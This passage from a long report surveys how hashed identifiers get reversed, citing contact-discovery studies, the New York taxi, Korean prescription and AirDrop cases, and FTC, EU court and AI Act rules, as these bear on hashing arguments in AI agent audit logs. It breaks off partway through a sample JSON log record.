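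A search from scratch also takes less time per record as the collection grows. Increasing the collection from 10,000 hashes to a million lengthened the search only from 15.3 to 15.9 hours, an effect that Morris and Thompson had noticed in password files. Having a very large log therefore does not protect an organization's records.

A year later, the same team published an extended study, *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* (Hagen, Weinert and colleagues). Their search from scratch took about five minutes at most, even though it ran on a consumer machine instead of a computing cluster. The speedup came from better use of existing software, and the hash functions were no weaker than before. Any search time cited in defense of a hashed field is therefore likely to go out of date quickly, perhaps years before the log is due to be deleted.

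Salting and slow hashing, the standard protections for passwords, don't suit contact discovery well. Two people who have the same friend in their address books must send the service the same value, so the app can't give every record its own salt. A single salt shared by all users prevents attackers from reusing tables made for other services, but it doesn't prevent a new search. According to Hagen and colleagues, slow hashing could make an attack require millions of times more computation, but it would also slow down users' phones and the service's servers. An audit log doesn't have to match strangers' address books, so its operator is freer to give each record its own secret value.

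The 2021 study strictly advises against plain hashing in contact discovery when the identifiers are phone numbers, short user names or email addresses. By 2022 Signal had stopped using hashes and was matching contacts inside a protected area of its servers' processors. Hagen and colleagues caution that such hardware offers no provable guarantee and has suffered serious attacks. They prefer private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest. But for a service with two billion users, one of the fastest versions would require each user to download about eight gigabytes first. Judging by their privacy policies, five of the eleven messengers in the 2022 survey still relied on hashing alone.

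### Asking the service instead of reversing the hash

Even when address books are better protected, anyone can submit phone numbers in bulk and record which ones have accounts, because contact discovery is designed to tell users this. In 2019, Hagen and colleagues checked a tenth of all US mobile numbers on WhatsApp and all of them on Signal within a few weeks. Both services tightened their limits on lookups after learning of the results.

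Despite WhatsApp's new limits, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, submitted 63 billion candidate phone numbers from a single university server between December 2024 and April 2025 and found 3.5 billion accounts. They checked more than 100 million numbers an hour, and WhatsApp never blocked the server. The experiment did not involve reversing hashes. The researchers had first reported the weak limits in September 2024, but the company took almost a year to discuss them. By early October 2025, they had confirmed that new countermeasures worked, including a cap on how many different accounts one user can look up over time.

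Instead of publishing hashes, an operator could keep them private and let auditors submit a value to learn whether it appears in the log. Without a strict limit on how many different values each auditor may submit, an auditor could use this service to test guesses, just as they could with published hashes. Auditors usually have specific bookings to check, so such a limit should not hinder them much.

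Gegenhuber and colleagues found a weakness in Austrian mobile numbers similar to that of the assigned passwords of 1979. Austria has about nine million people, but its rules allow more than 500 billion mobile numbers, and trying them all would have taken nearly a year. Because phone companies issue the numbers in blocks, the researchers had to try only 480 million once they knew which blocks were in use. They point out that the larger range would help only if companies assigned numbers at random across it.

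A phone number recovered from an old log may also still be in use years later. About half the numbers in a huge collection that was taken from Facebook and became public in 2021 still belonged to active WhatsApp accounts roughly six years after they were gathered.

### How far the results apply to agent arguments

A phone number has the same hash whether it comes from an address book or from a tool call. If a log stores a plain hash of a phone number by itself, in the usual format, the contact-discovery results apply directly, and the log's operator should assume that any determined reader can recover the number. The same is largely true of email addresses, though recovery of any particular address is less certain.

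The percentages don't carry over to agent logs. The brokers' samples came from consumers' phones, and people enter their personal addresses on many websites that are later breached. An agent that handles a company's mail will often write to business addresses, which may be missing from collections of leaked addresses. But a log reader who works at the company probably has its staff directory and customer list, which would work better than any such collection. The share of addresses that can be recovered from a given log could therefore be lower or higher than the specialists' 97%.

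The risk of recovery is even less certain for hashed account numbers, because none of these experiments tested them. The results for assigned passwords and Austrian phone numbers suggest that a designer should find out how the issuer picks account numbers before relying on their length to protect them.

The experiments also didn't test whether free text can be recovered from its hash, whether a single sentence or a note like the receptionist's about the scan and the daughter. Nobody attacked a single hash over several fields, like the one in the clinic's record, so these studies don't measure how well combining fields protects them when the fields are related or the reader already knows some of them.

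All the researchers also benefited from knowing, or being able to guess, exactly how the original value was written. Reardon and colleagues hashed each leaked address in six ways to cover upper and lower case and three hash functions. Hagen and colleagues assumed that phone numbers were written as digits with a country code and no spaces. If a log hashed its arguments in a private, undocumented layout, an outsider would struggle to recover them until the layout became known. Published log formats remove that obstacle so that auditors can recompute the hashes.

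Nobody appears to have published an experiment on recovering hashed arguments from a real agent's logs. Khan and Kumar K S came closest with their study of 45 coding sessions, but they counted access keys in readable text. For a proper test, researchers would need to keep the logs' original arguments securely so that they could check each recovered value. They would also need to report results separately for each kind of field, and for an outsider and an employee with the patient register, because an average would hide the differences that a designer most needs to know.

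## Released records whose coded identifiers were reversed

In the experiments, researchers tested whether they could reverse a hash. Three real cases also show how coded records reached people who could decode them, and what happened to the people the codes stood for.

### New York's taxi numbers

In March 2014, New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission posted a chart of taxi traffic on Twitter. Chris Whong, an open-data advocate, filed a records request for the underlying data and received records of more than 173 million taxi trips from 2013, according to Gotham Gazette's *TLC's Unintended Taxicab Confession*. The records included the time and exact coordinates of every pickup and drop-off. The commission had replaced the driver's license number and the medallion number, which identifies the taxi and appears on its roof, with hashes made by MD5, an old hash function.

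Whong put the files online in June, and a Reddit user noticed that one driver seemed to be doing an unusually large amount of business. Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, recognized that driver's code as the MD5 hash of the character 0. The busy driver was a data error, but the code showed that the commission had hashed the numbers without adding anything to them.

License numbers had six digits, or seven if they began with a 5, and medallion numbers followed one of three short patterns of letters and digits. Pandurangan counted about 3 million possible license numbers and 19 million possible medallion numbers, or 22 million in all. Gotham Gazette puts the total at 24 million. Both totals are far below the billion possible Social Security numbers. Hashing all 22 million took less than two minutes, and decoding the whole dataset took under an hour on about ten computers. Public records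 linked license numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could find out who drove each trip and calculate what that driver had earned.

MD5's best-known flaw, that people can construct two inputs with the same hash, does not help anyone recover a license number, although MD5 got some of the blame. A newer function would still have left only 22 million possible inputs to try. Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, set aside the choice of MD5 and blamed the commission for not attaching long random strings, or salt, to the numbers. A commenter objected that the commission had needed a secret key, the same objection Kaminsky had made to Felten.

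Pandurangan suggested that the commission could have given each driver and taxi a random number to use throughout the file, or encrypted the real numbers with a secret key. Naked Security's *South Korea* later recommended a keyed hash, with the key destroyed before publication. All three methods keep each taxi's trips linked, which researchers studying traffic need. Destroying the key would not suit an audit log, though, because an investigator may later need it to check a disputed booking.

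### What the times and places still revealed

Random replacement numbers would have given the taxis limited protection. *Anonymizing NYC Taxi Data* (2016) reports that, even with perfect replacement numbers, over 91% of taxis could be identified by matching the trips against separate sightings of medallion numbers at known times and places. The sightings were simulated, so the figure applies to someone who has collected that many.

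The release contained no passenger identifiers, but some passengers could be identified too. Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* describes how a graduate student, Anthony Tockar, found dated press photographs of two film stars getting in or out of taxis. He matched the medallion numbers visible in the photographs to the decoded data, which showed where each star had gone and what the ride had cost. Gawker did the same for other celebrities and reported that several had left no recorded tip. It then learned that the database showed a tip of zero for most people who paid in cash, so a recorded zero didn't necessarily mean that the passenger hadn't tipped.

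Tockar also looked at passengers picked up outside a strip club between midnight and 6 a.m., an analysis that did not require taxi numbers. *Anyone Interested in Data Anonymization or Differential Privacy Should Read This* (2014) quotes Tockar's explanation that closely clustered drop-offs suggested a frequent customer. According to mathbabe's *De-anonymizing what used to be anonymous* (2014), Tockar found out where one such man lived and obtained a picture of him.

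The commission left medallion numbers out of later releases but kept the exact coordinates. In *Analyzing 1.1 Billion NYC Taxi and Uber Trips, with a Vengeance* (2015), the software developer Todd Schneider could see that somebody had taken a taxi 106.6 miles from a particular spot in Brooklyn to an oceanfront house in East Hampton and tipped $110.50. Schneider suggested replacing coordinates with census tracts, which are small statistical areas. A follow-up posted under the username toddwschneider, *40% of NYC Taxi Trips are Uniquely Identified* (2015), found that the pickup and drop-off tracts and the hour of pickup still singled out 40% of trips. The record of a unique trip doesn't name the passenger, but someone who already knows roughly when and where a friend took a taxi can find the other details of the ride.

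The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *TLC Trip Records User Guide* (2019) describes taxi locations only by numbered zones, each about the size of a neighborhood. Zones protect passengers better than precise coordinates but make some research harder. Fortune (2018) reported on a graduate student who used the coordinates in earlier records to study how Wall Street interacts with the Federal Reserve around its interest-rate votes.

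The clinic's hashed record has a similar gap because it leaves the receptionist and the time readable. A colleague who saw a patient at that desk at 10:14 knows whose booking it was, and using a keyed hash or a commitment for the arguments would not prevent this.

### Registration numbers in Korean prescriptions

South Korea's resident registration numbers have 13 digits. The first six are the holder's date of birth, and the seventh depends on sex and century of birth. The next four stand for a place, the twelfth separates people who would otherwise share a number, and the last is a check digit calculated from the other twelve.

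Sweeney and Yoo's *De-anonymizing South Korean Resident Registration Numbers Shared in Prescription Data* (2015) examined 23,163 coded registration numbers in the records of deceased patients. The coding replaced each digit with a letter, using one substitution for odd positions and another for even ones, and did not involve hashing.

Sweeney and Yoo first worked out the substitution by reasoning about what the digits mean. For example, a two-digit month always begins with 0 or 1, and only two letters appeared in that position. They decoded most of the other letters by similar reasoning about days, sex and the sequence digit, and used the check digit to decode the rest. In a separate experiment, they ignored the meanings and had a computer search for substitutions that made every check digit correct. The search found ten, but only one used all the digits that occur in real identifiers, and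 it was the one they had found by reasoning.

The result decoded all 23,163 numbers. The check digit was correct in all but two. One was a foreign resident's number, which follows different rules, and the other appeared to contain a typing error. More records made the code easier to break because every number was evidence about the same substitution.

A hash has no such substitution to solve, but the number's structure would still help someone guess it. Anyone who knows a patient's date of birth and sex already knows seven of the 13 digits, and the check digit is calculated from the others. That leaves five digits, so there are at most 100,000 possibilities, compared with ten trillion for 13 random digits.

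Sweeney and Yoo suggested that a strong hash such as MD5 would be better than reversible coding. Naked Security called this naive and pointed to the taxi case. The criticism is only partly fair, because Sweeney and Yoo also warned that hashing may not protect short numbers. They thought randomly assigned numbers would have made their own work much harder, if not impossible.

The dataset resembled one at the center of a Korean court dispute. A pharmacy foundation had collected prescriptions through its pharmacy software and supplied them to IMS Health Korea, a medical data company. Park (2020), in *처방정보의 비식별화를 통한 제3자 제공과 관련한 형사판결 검토*, a lawyer's commentary on the criminal judgment, explains that the foundation first encoded patients' registration numbers by letter substitution. In 2014, after a ministry warned that this was weak, it switched to SHA-512, a modern hash function. Later that year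 it hashed each patient's name, date of birth and sex instead of the registration number.

However, the foundation also gave the company tables that matched the new codes to the old ones, so the court concluded that the hashed records were still personal data, like the letter-coded ones. An operator who replaces the plain hashes in an audit log with something stronger could make the same mistake by keeping a table that links the old values to the new ones, or by leaving old copies of the log in circulation.

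About 2,000 doctors and patients had also sued for damages. Korea Biomedical Review reports that the civil court found a breach of privacy law, because the early coding was so weak that people could be identified. The court awarded no damages, partly because the data had not left IMS Health Korea and nobody had used it in a crime.

### AirDrop hashes kept in phone logs

The case closest to an audit log involves AirDrop, Apple's service for sending files directly between nearby devices. Protesters in Hong Kong used it widely in 2019, partly because it works without an internet connection. In January 2024, Beijing's judicial bureau announced that a forensic institute had found a way to identify people who sent material over AirDrop. The bureau said police had already identified multiple suspects, as reported in TechCentral's *China says it’s cracked Apple AirDrop encryption* (2024).

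Like some messaging apps, AirDrop uses hashes for contact discovery. The sender's device transmits hashes of its owner's phone number and email address, and the recipient's device checks them against its own contacts. Cryptographer Matthew Green's post *Attack of the week* (2024), on Cryptography Engineering, notes that the hashes appear to be unsalted and that the Chinese authorities almost certainly have good ways to collect email addresses to test against them.

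The recipient's device also kept these hashes in its log files, so an investigator could examine a recipient's phone afterwards and didn't have to be nearby when someone sent a file. The senders had no control over that log and probably didn't know it existed.

The number of people identified comes only from a government with an interest in discouraging such messages. The method has independent support from researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, who had reported the weakness to Apple in May 2019 and confirm on their project site, PrivateDrop, that the log files hold senders' hashed identifiers.

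The log holds only 40 bits of each hash, but that still allows about 1.1 trillion values, roughly nine times the number of possible mobile numbers that Hagen and colleagues counted worldwide. A shortened hash therefore usually matches only one number or a handful. The Darmstadt researchers write that a few phone numbers or addresses may share the same shortened value, but police could narrow these down by other means.

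In 2020 the researchers gave Apple a replacement based on private set intersection, which added well under a second of delay in their prototype. TU Darmstadt's *Failing to act* (2024) explains that with this replacement, messages that end up in a device log would be useless for identifying the sender. Apple told the researchers it would fix the problem in iOS 16 in 2022, but it had not done so by January 2024. Green speculates that a fix had also become politically awkward for Apple because it depends heavily on China. Green mentions less logging as another option, but not a proper solution, because a malicious recipient could still collect the hashes directly.

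### Who held the data and what harm followed

| | New York taxis | Korean prescriptions | AirDrop logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the coded data | Anyone who downloaded it | A medical data company | Recipients, and police who examined their phones |
| What was predictable | The format of license and medallion numbers | Birth date, sex, check digit | Phone numbers and many email addresses |
| Harm shown | The press published celebrities' trips, and a student located a club visitor's home | None that the civil court accepted | Senders identified, according to Beijing |
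| Harm only possible | Exposure of drivers' incomes and homes | Exposure of living patients' prescriptions | Punishment of the senders |

A stronger code did not reliably mean less harm. The Korean letters were by far the easiest to decode, but the company that held them had little reason to decode them and, as far as the civil court could tell, did not share them. AirDrop used a modern hash function, but its logs reached police who were looking for the senders. A designer deciding how to protect an audit log therefore has to consider who might obtain it and what they would want from it, as well as how many guesses they would need.

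These cases don't show how often coded records fail, because a hashed dataset that nobody decoded would not have made the news. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer argue in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018) that the well-known failures resulted from poor anonymization and that established methods would have prevented them. Their argument fits the taxi numbers and the Korean letters, which had obvious remedies, but it fits the taxi trips less well because hiding the passengers meant removing detail that researchers wanted.

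Other failures never become public. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), about a release of Australian travel records, warns that organizations also share identifiable datasets without the affected people finding out. The FTC has brought cases involving hashed data against Nomi and BetterHelp, but a regulator also chooses which cases to pursue. The taxi flaw was found within days because the files were public and someone noticed a stray zero. Few people outside an organization see its audit log, so a similar flaw there could go unnoticed for years.

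## How regulators and courts treat hashed data and audit logs

American cases about hashed data have mostly depended on what a company promised and whether anyone could still track or identify people. In the EU, the legal test is whether a particular holder of the data could identify the person. Regulators and courts seldom consider how many guesses it would take to reverse a hash. EU law also requires some organizations to keep an AI system's logs for months, which can conflict with a person's right to have data deleted.

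### What the FTC held against Nomi and BetterHelp

The FTC's view of hashing has barely changed since Felten's post in 2012. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, an FTC staff post from July 2024, counts data as anonymous only if nobody can ever associate it with a person again. Staff added that a company can't excuse misusing an identifier on the grounds that it is unreadable. The post is not law, however. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so its cases depend heavily on what companies told their customers.

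Nomi Technologies sold shops a service that tracked customers through their phones. Its sensors picked up each phone's MAC address, a 12-digit identifier that the phone sends out when it looks for a Wi-Fi network, and Nomi hashed the address before storing it. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Nomi Technologies, Inc*, Nomi collected information about roughly nine million devices between January and September 2013. A phone had the same hash on every visit, so Nomi could tell a shop what share of its customers came back and how many had also been to another branch. In the complaint, the FTC calls the hash a persistent unique identifier. It does not allege that anyone recovered an address from a hash, and Nomi didn't need to do so to produce its reports.

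Both charges were about Nomi's privacy policy, not hashing itself. The policy promised that people could opt out in any shop that used the service, and the FTC argued that it also implied they would be told when a shop was using it. Nomi provided neither. People could opt out only on its website, where they had to enter the MAC addresses of all their devices, the information that hashing was supposed to keep out of Nomi's files. Two of the five commissioners dissented, as The National Law Review reported. The case shows how the FTC regards a stable hash, but it is not a ruling that storing one is illegal.

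In the BetterHelp case, the recipient of the hashes did identify people. BetterHelp, an online counseling service, had told some users that it would never share their email addresses with anyone. The FTC's *In the Matter of BetterHelp, Inc* alleges that in 2017 and 2018 it uploaded lists of more than 7 million users' and visitors' addresses to Facebook, which matched over 4 million of them to accounts. BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, but only to protect them in a breach. Facebook knew its users' addresses, so it could recognize their hashes, and it disclosed in its standard terms that it would.

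BetterHelp had people's email addresses only because they had looked for therapy, so Facebook learned this about everyone whose hashed address it matched. A cancer clinic that gave its audit log to an insurer could expose its patients in the same way. The insurer has a list of its own members, and if it recognized a member's hashed email address in the log, hiding the department and the note would do little to conceal that the member was a patient.

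BetterHelp settled, so no court tested these allegations at trial. According to FTC announcements, the order required the company to pay $7.8 million to consumers, tell the recipients to delete the data, and limit how long it keeps personal information under a set schedule. In a separate class action, BetterHelp argued that it had collected only a limited amount of anonymized data. A federal judge allowed privacy claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Greenlights Privacy Claims in BetterHelp Suit* (2024).

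FTC staff connect these cases with two later ones that did not depend on hashes. Premom, a fertility app, allegedly shared phones' advertising and device identifiers after promising to share only non-identifiable data. InMarket allegedly used a device identifier to follow people across apps without their informed consent. An advertising identifier is a large random number, so there is no original value to recover from it. A clinic that replaced the hashed patient numbers in its log with random codes would therefore still have a problem with the FTC if it called the log anonymous while readers could use the codes to follow each patient.

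In *Federal Trade Commission Hashes Out Aggressive Interpretation of Data Anonymization*, the lawyers Perry and Watson object that almost no data could meet a test containing the word "never". They point out that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires only that the risk of identification be very small, even though it protects some of the most sensitive data. They also warn that a company could truthfully call data anonymous in Europe and be accused of deception for the same claim in the United States. Their objection to the wording is fair, but the test matters most to companies that advertise their data as anonymous. A log operator can avoid much of the risk by describing its records as hashed and saying who could still link or identify them.

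### What companies have told American courts

Companies have argued both that hashing makes data anonymous and that it doesn't. Reardon and colleagues, who collected court filings about anonymity, list Google, Meta, Amazon and Disney as having argued that it does. The researchers' specialists recovered over 97% of the email addresses in data brokers' hashed samples.

Disney's case is the clearest example. Viewers who watched its programs through Roku devices sued because Disney had sent Adobe their viewing records along with the devices' hashed serial numbers. Disney replied that there was no basis to claim Adobe could link the hashes to people. Reardon and colleagues compare this with Adobe's marketing, which offers to help clients get to know the people behind their devices. Amazon's filings in a case about biometric data described hashed data as gibberish. The Google example is weaker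 because the passages quoted from its brief are about removing identifiers, adding small errors and encrypting logs, not specifically about hashing.

Meta has argued both for and against hashing as a way to de-identify data. In a lawsuit over health information collected through its tracking code, it relied on de-identification. According to an exhibit, the code hashes contact details before sending them, and Meta then compares those hashes with the hashed details of its own users. When Meta sued BrandTotal, a consulting firm that had collected data from Facebook, BrandTotal claimed to have anonymized user IDs by hashing them. Meta's expert witness called that claim misleading because even a properly hashed ID lets someone connect a user's entries and so discover who the user is.

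These filings are weak evidence about hashing, since lawyers argue what helps their clients. Most of the cases ended without a ruling on hashing. The judge dismissed the Google complaint as too vague, the plaintiffs dropped the Amazon case, and Meta and BrandTotal agreed to an injunction. The court in the Disney case did rule on coded identifiers, and dismissed the claim in 2015 because it counted only information that identifies a person by itself. Reardon and colleagues observe that even a Social Security number might fail that test.

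The Disney case concerned the Video Privacy Protection Act, which restricts what companies may disclose about people's viewing. Federal appeals courts disagree about how to apply it to device identifiers. The Second, Third and Ninth Circuits ask whether an ordinary person could readily identify the viewer. In the Ninth Circuit's case, the judges accepted that Adobe might be able to identify the viewer but still ruled for the company that had sent it the data. The First Circuit asks whether the information is reasonably and foreseeably likely to reveal who watched what, which allows for a recipient with unusual knowledge. The act doesn't cover a clinic's log, but the choice of test would matter a great deal for one, because an ordinary person couldn't identify a patient from a hashed patient number, but an administrator with the patient register could.

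In 2023 a Washington state appeals court sided with the state against Johnson & Johnson, finding that full service dates in patient data created more risk than HIPAA allows. The state had sued the company over opioids and supplied 11 years of Medicaid claims, and the company also wanted the month and day of each service. Its expert testified that the risk of identifying patients was close to zero. The state's expert, Latanya Sweeney, then showed what a capable recipient could do by matching 191 hospice patients in the data to named records. Audit logs normally record the time of every call to the second, so a US clinic that wanted to share one as de-identified health data would have to deal with the timestamps as well as the hashes.

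### When coded data counts as personal in the EU

EU law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Data is pseudonymized if nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information, which the organization must keep separately and protect. Data is anonymous if the person is not, or is no longer, identifiable, and data protection law doesn't apply to it.

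Whether someone is legally identifiable depends on the means that the holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. This test is more lenient than the FTC's "never", because a remote chance of identification doesn't make data personal. A record can also become personal data as computers get faster.

A plain hash of a predictable value, such as a phone number, fits the definition of pseudonymized data poorly. The additional information needed to identify someone is a list of possible phone numbers, which a clinic cannot keep from anyone. With a random code, that information is a table linking codes to people, and the clinic can restrict access to it. A keyed hash fits better than a plain hash because the clinic can store the key separately.

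The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, classed hashing as pseudonymization in *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*. It did so for hashing with or without a salt, because someone might still guess the input. It also held that if an organization keeps its original records and gives someone else a masked copy, the copy remains personal data.

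The Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a paper on hashing in 2019. They did not rule out treating hashed data as anonymous, but they required a risk analysis of the particular technique and data, including how predictable the inputs are and what other information is linked to the hash. An organization would also have to remove anything that allows identification and have good reason to expect the protection to outlast the data's useful life, so if a clinic keeps a log for ten years, the protection would have to withstand ten years of improvement in computers.

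The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, issued draft guidelines on pseudonymization for consultation in January 2025. The guidelines treat keys and matching tables as additional information that must be kept separate. They also describe pseudonymized data as personal even if someone else holds the additional information. Eight months later, the EU's highest court rejected this second position as a general rule.

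### EDPS v SRB

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took control of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and sold it to Banco Santander. It later invited Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation, and it sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment had a random 33-digit code in place of a name. Only the SRB could link the codes to people, and it had created them for audit purposes, so that it could prove in court that it had considered every comment.

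Five complaints followed, because the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found a breach of the duty to tell people who will receive their data. The SRB answered that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands, and in 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision. Some commentary still describes the law as it stood then. Perry and Watson, for instance, present the 2023 ruling as a landmark decision of the Court of Justice, but it came from the General Court, which is a lower court, and no longer stands.

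The Court of Justice of the European Union set that ruling aside on 4 September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, but agreed with the SRB that pseudonymized data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which could link them to the people who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the SRB's safeguards nor identify the writers in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other information. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met those conditions.

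The Court didn't have to decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone, because the SRB lost on its duty to tell people who would receive their data. That duty applies when an organization collects the data, so the Court judged it from the SRB's position at that time. A clinic that plans to send coded logs to a storage company would likewise have to tell its patients, even if the company could never identify them. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to consider the SRB's remaining argument, about its right to good administration.

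The Supervisor had feared that organizations could escape data protection law by passing coded data to outsiders. The Court answered that if the recipient passes the data on to someone who can reasonably identify the people in it, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the new holder does with it. Data can also indirectly become personal for an organization that gives it to someone with the means to identify people.

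Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, emphasizes that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. The digital rights group EDRi, in *When data relate to us*, instead places the judgment among rulings that resisted attempts to narrow the definition of personal data. The judgment supports both readings. The Court relaxed the rules for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, but it also held that a person's opinions always relate to that person, and it left the SRB's duties intact.

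The same reasoning can be applied to the clinic's log, although the SRB's codes were random and no court has applied the judgment to hashed tool calls:

- **The clinic.** The patient fields are personal data whatever method the clinic uses, as long as it has the register, the key or the openings that link them to patients.
- **A storage company without the key.** If the clinic used a keyed hash, the hashed fields may not be personal data for the company. If it used a plain hash of a phone number, the company could find the number and probably its owner. A plain hash of a patient number is less clear, because the company might recover the number and still have no lawful way to learn whose it is.
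- **An auditor with the key.** The fields are personal data again, because the auditor can test the names of known patients.

These answers cover only the patient. The record also shows that receptionist 12 made a booking at 10:14, which is personal data about that employee for anyone who can identify them. The free-text note may relate to two people, because the Court treats an opinion as information about both its author and its subject. Data protection law would therefore still apply to part of the log even if the patient's identity were perfectly hidden.

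### The AI Act's duty to keep logs

Data protection law pushes organizations to keep less data, but the AI Act requires some of them to keep logs for high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and AI used as a safety component in certain products. An agent that only books appointments would probably not be high-risk, but one that decided which emergency patients to treat first would be. Under the act, a company that develops a high-risk system is a provider, and an organization that uses one is a deployer.

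| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, when designing the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months |

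Article 12 requires logs to record events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and check how it operates in use. For most systems, it doesn't list the fields a log must contain. It doesn't mention tool calls or hashes, and it leaves open whether a log must contain readable arguments or can store hashes instead. A vendor that advertises a log format as compliant with Article 12 is therefore giving its own interpretation of a general standard.

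Remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd, is the exception. The system's log must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. Because the law requires the input data itself, a log that held only a hash would be hard to defend unless the operator kept the input somewhere else. For an agent, the better argument for keeping some content is practical. If an agent books the wrong patients into oncology, a log of hashes alone may not let anyone identify the risk, and identifying risks is one of the purposes of logging in Article 12.

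The AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months but no maximum. Articles 19 and 26 let other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, set a different period. Data protection law forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so an organization can't justify keeping readable arguments indefinitely just because the AI Act requires a log.

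These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. The European Union explained that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

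The amendment changes neighboring articles but not the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. However, it lets the European Commission limit some duties for AI in products where product law already gives equal or better protection. That power covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the Commission could excuse a manufacturer from a logging duty but not the hospital that uses its product. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the exceptions. The amendment also confirms that, apart from two provisions unrelated to logging, the AI Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

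### Erasing a patient from a log

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, such as when the organization no longer needs the data, relied on consent that they have withdrawn, or processed the data unlawfully. The right doesn't cover data the organization needs to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim.

Suppose the clinic's agent is a high-risk system, the logging duties are in force, and a patient asks for erasure two months after a booking. The clinic has to keep its log for at least four more months, so it can refuse to delete whatever it needs to meet that duty. It would have a good case for keeping the time, the tool and the outcome, but a weaker one for the sentence about the patient's daughter, because Article 12 doesn't clearly require it. Before December 2027, the clinic cannot rely on these AI Act duties,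 though medical records law may require it to keep some of the same information.

The GDPR allows an exception to erasure where another law requires the data, and the AI Act's retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. Neither law specifies which fields of an agent's log must be kept and which must be erased. The most cautious solution is to separate these fields in advance, so that the clinic can delete the patient's details and keep the record that the agent acted. Some of the draft log formats published in 2026 provide for this with a tombstone record, which marks where content was deleted.

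The hash usually remains after other data is deleted, and its legal status is unsettled. EDPS v SRB concerned the duty to inform people, not the duty to erase their data. The Court held that whose perspective decides whether data is personal depends on the circumstances of the processing. Since the duty to erase falls on the organization that controls the data, a court would probably judge the remaining hash from the clinic's position, as the Court judged the duty to inform from the SRB's. On that view, a plain hash of the patient number is still personal data after the clinic deletes the arguments, because the clinic still has its patient register and could hash the number of the patient who asked for erasure to find the booking again.

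If the clinic deletes readable arguments from a record in a hash chain, the next record still holds a hash calculated from them, and that hash can confirm a correct guess about what was deleted. A designer who wants content to be erasable has to keep predictable content out of the chain's calculations from the start, for example by including only a commitment to it.

The clinic has the strongest case for treating the remaining value as anonymous if it used commitments and has destroyed every copy of the arguments and their openings, including those in backups. The case is similar for a keyed hash once the clinic has destroyed the key, but one key usually covers many records, so destroying it for one patient would stop investigators from checking everyone else's bookings. Under either method, the record as a whole might still be personal data because the time and receptionist are readable.

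Erasure is also harder when others hold copies. The GDPR requires an organization to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and the FTC ordered BetterHelp to contact the companies that had received its lists. But under EDPS v SRB, a storage company that holds only keyed hashes may not have personal data, and it may be unable to find the patient's records without the clinic's help. The judgment does not settle whether the clinic must have those copies deleted. If the clinic records which log entries it sent to whom, it can at least ask for their deletion.

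## What the 2026 draft formats for agent logs store

The AI Act leaves open which fields most logs must contain. Six Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose formats for records of what AI agents or models do. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and a draft lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it. All six are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed. Some are labelled "standards track", but that is only the status their authors hope to reach.

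Of the six drafts, four replace sensitive content with plain hashes, one can hash each field with its own salt, and one keeps everything in readable form.

None of these formats seems to be widely used outside its author's own projects. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) reports no known outside implementation and says that no regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted a collection of these records as evidence. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) lists eleven implementations, but eight come from Farley's own organizations. The other three, from Microsoft, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, handle related tasks such as checking receipts but don't issue them.

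### Plain hashes with and without a warning

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, bans raw inputs and outputs from the log. The record of a tool call must instead hold the tool's name and a SHA-256 hash of its parameters, another word for the arguments. In the August version of the format, the clinic's booking might look like this, with invented values and shortened identifiers:

```json
{
  "record_id": "5d0c...d912",
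  "timestamp": "2026-11-09T10:14:32.000Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:front-desk.clinic.example",
  "agent_version": "3.1.0",
  "session_id": "b771...40ac",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "book_appointment",
    "parameters_hash": "5be0...c41a"
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L1",
  "record_phase": "post_execution",
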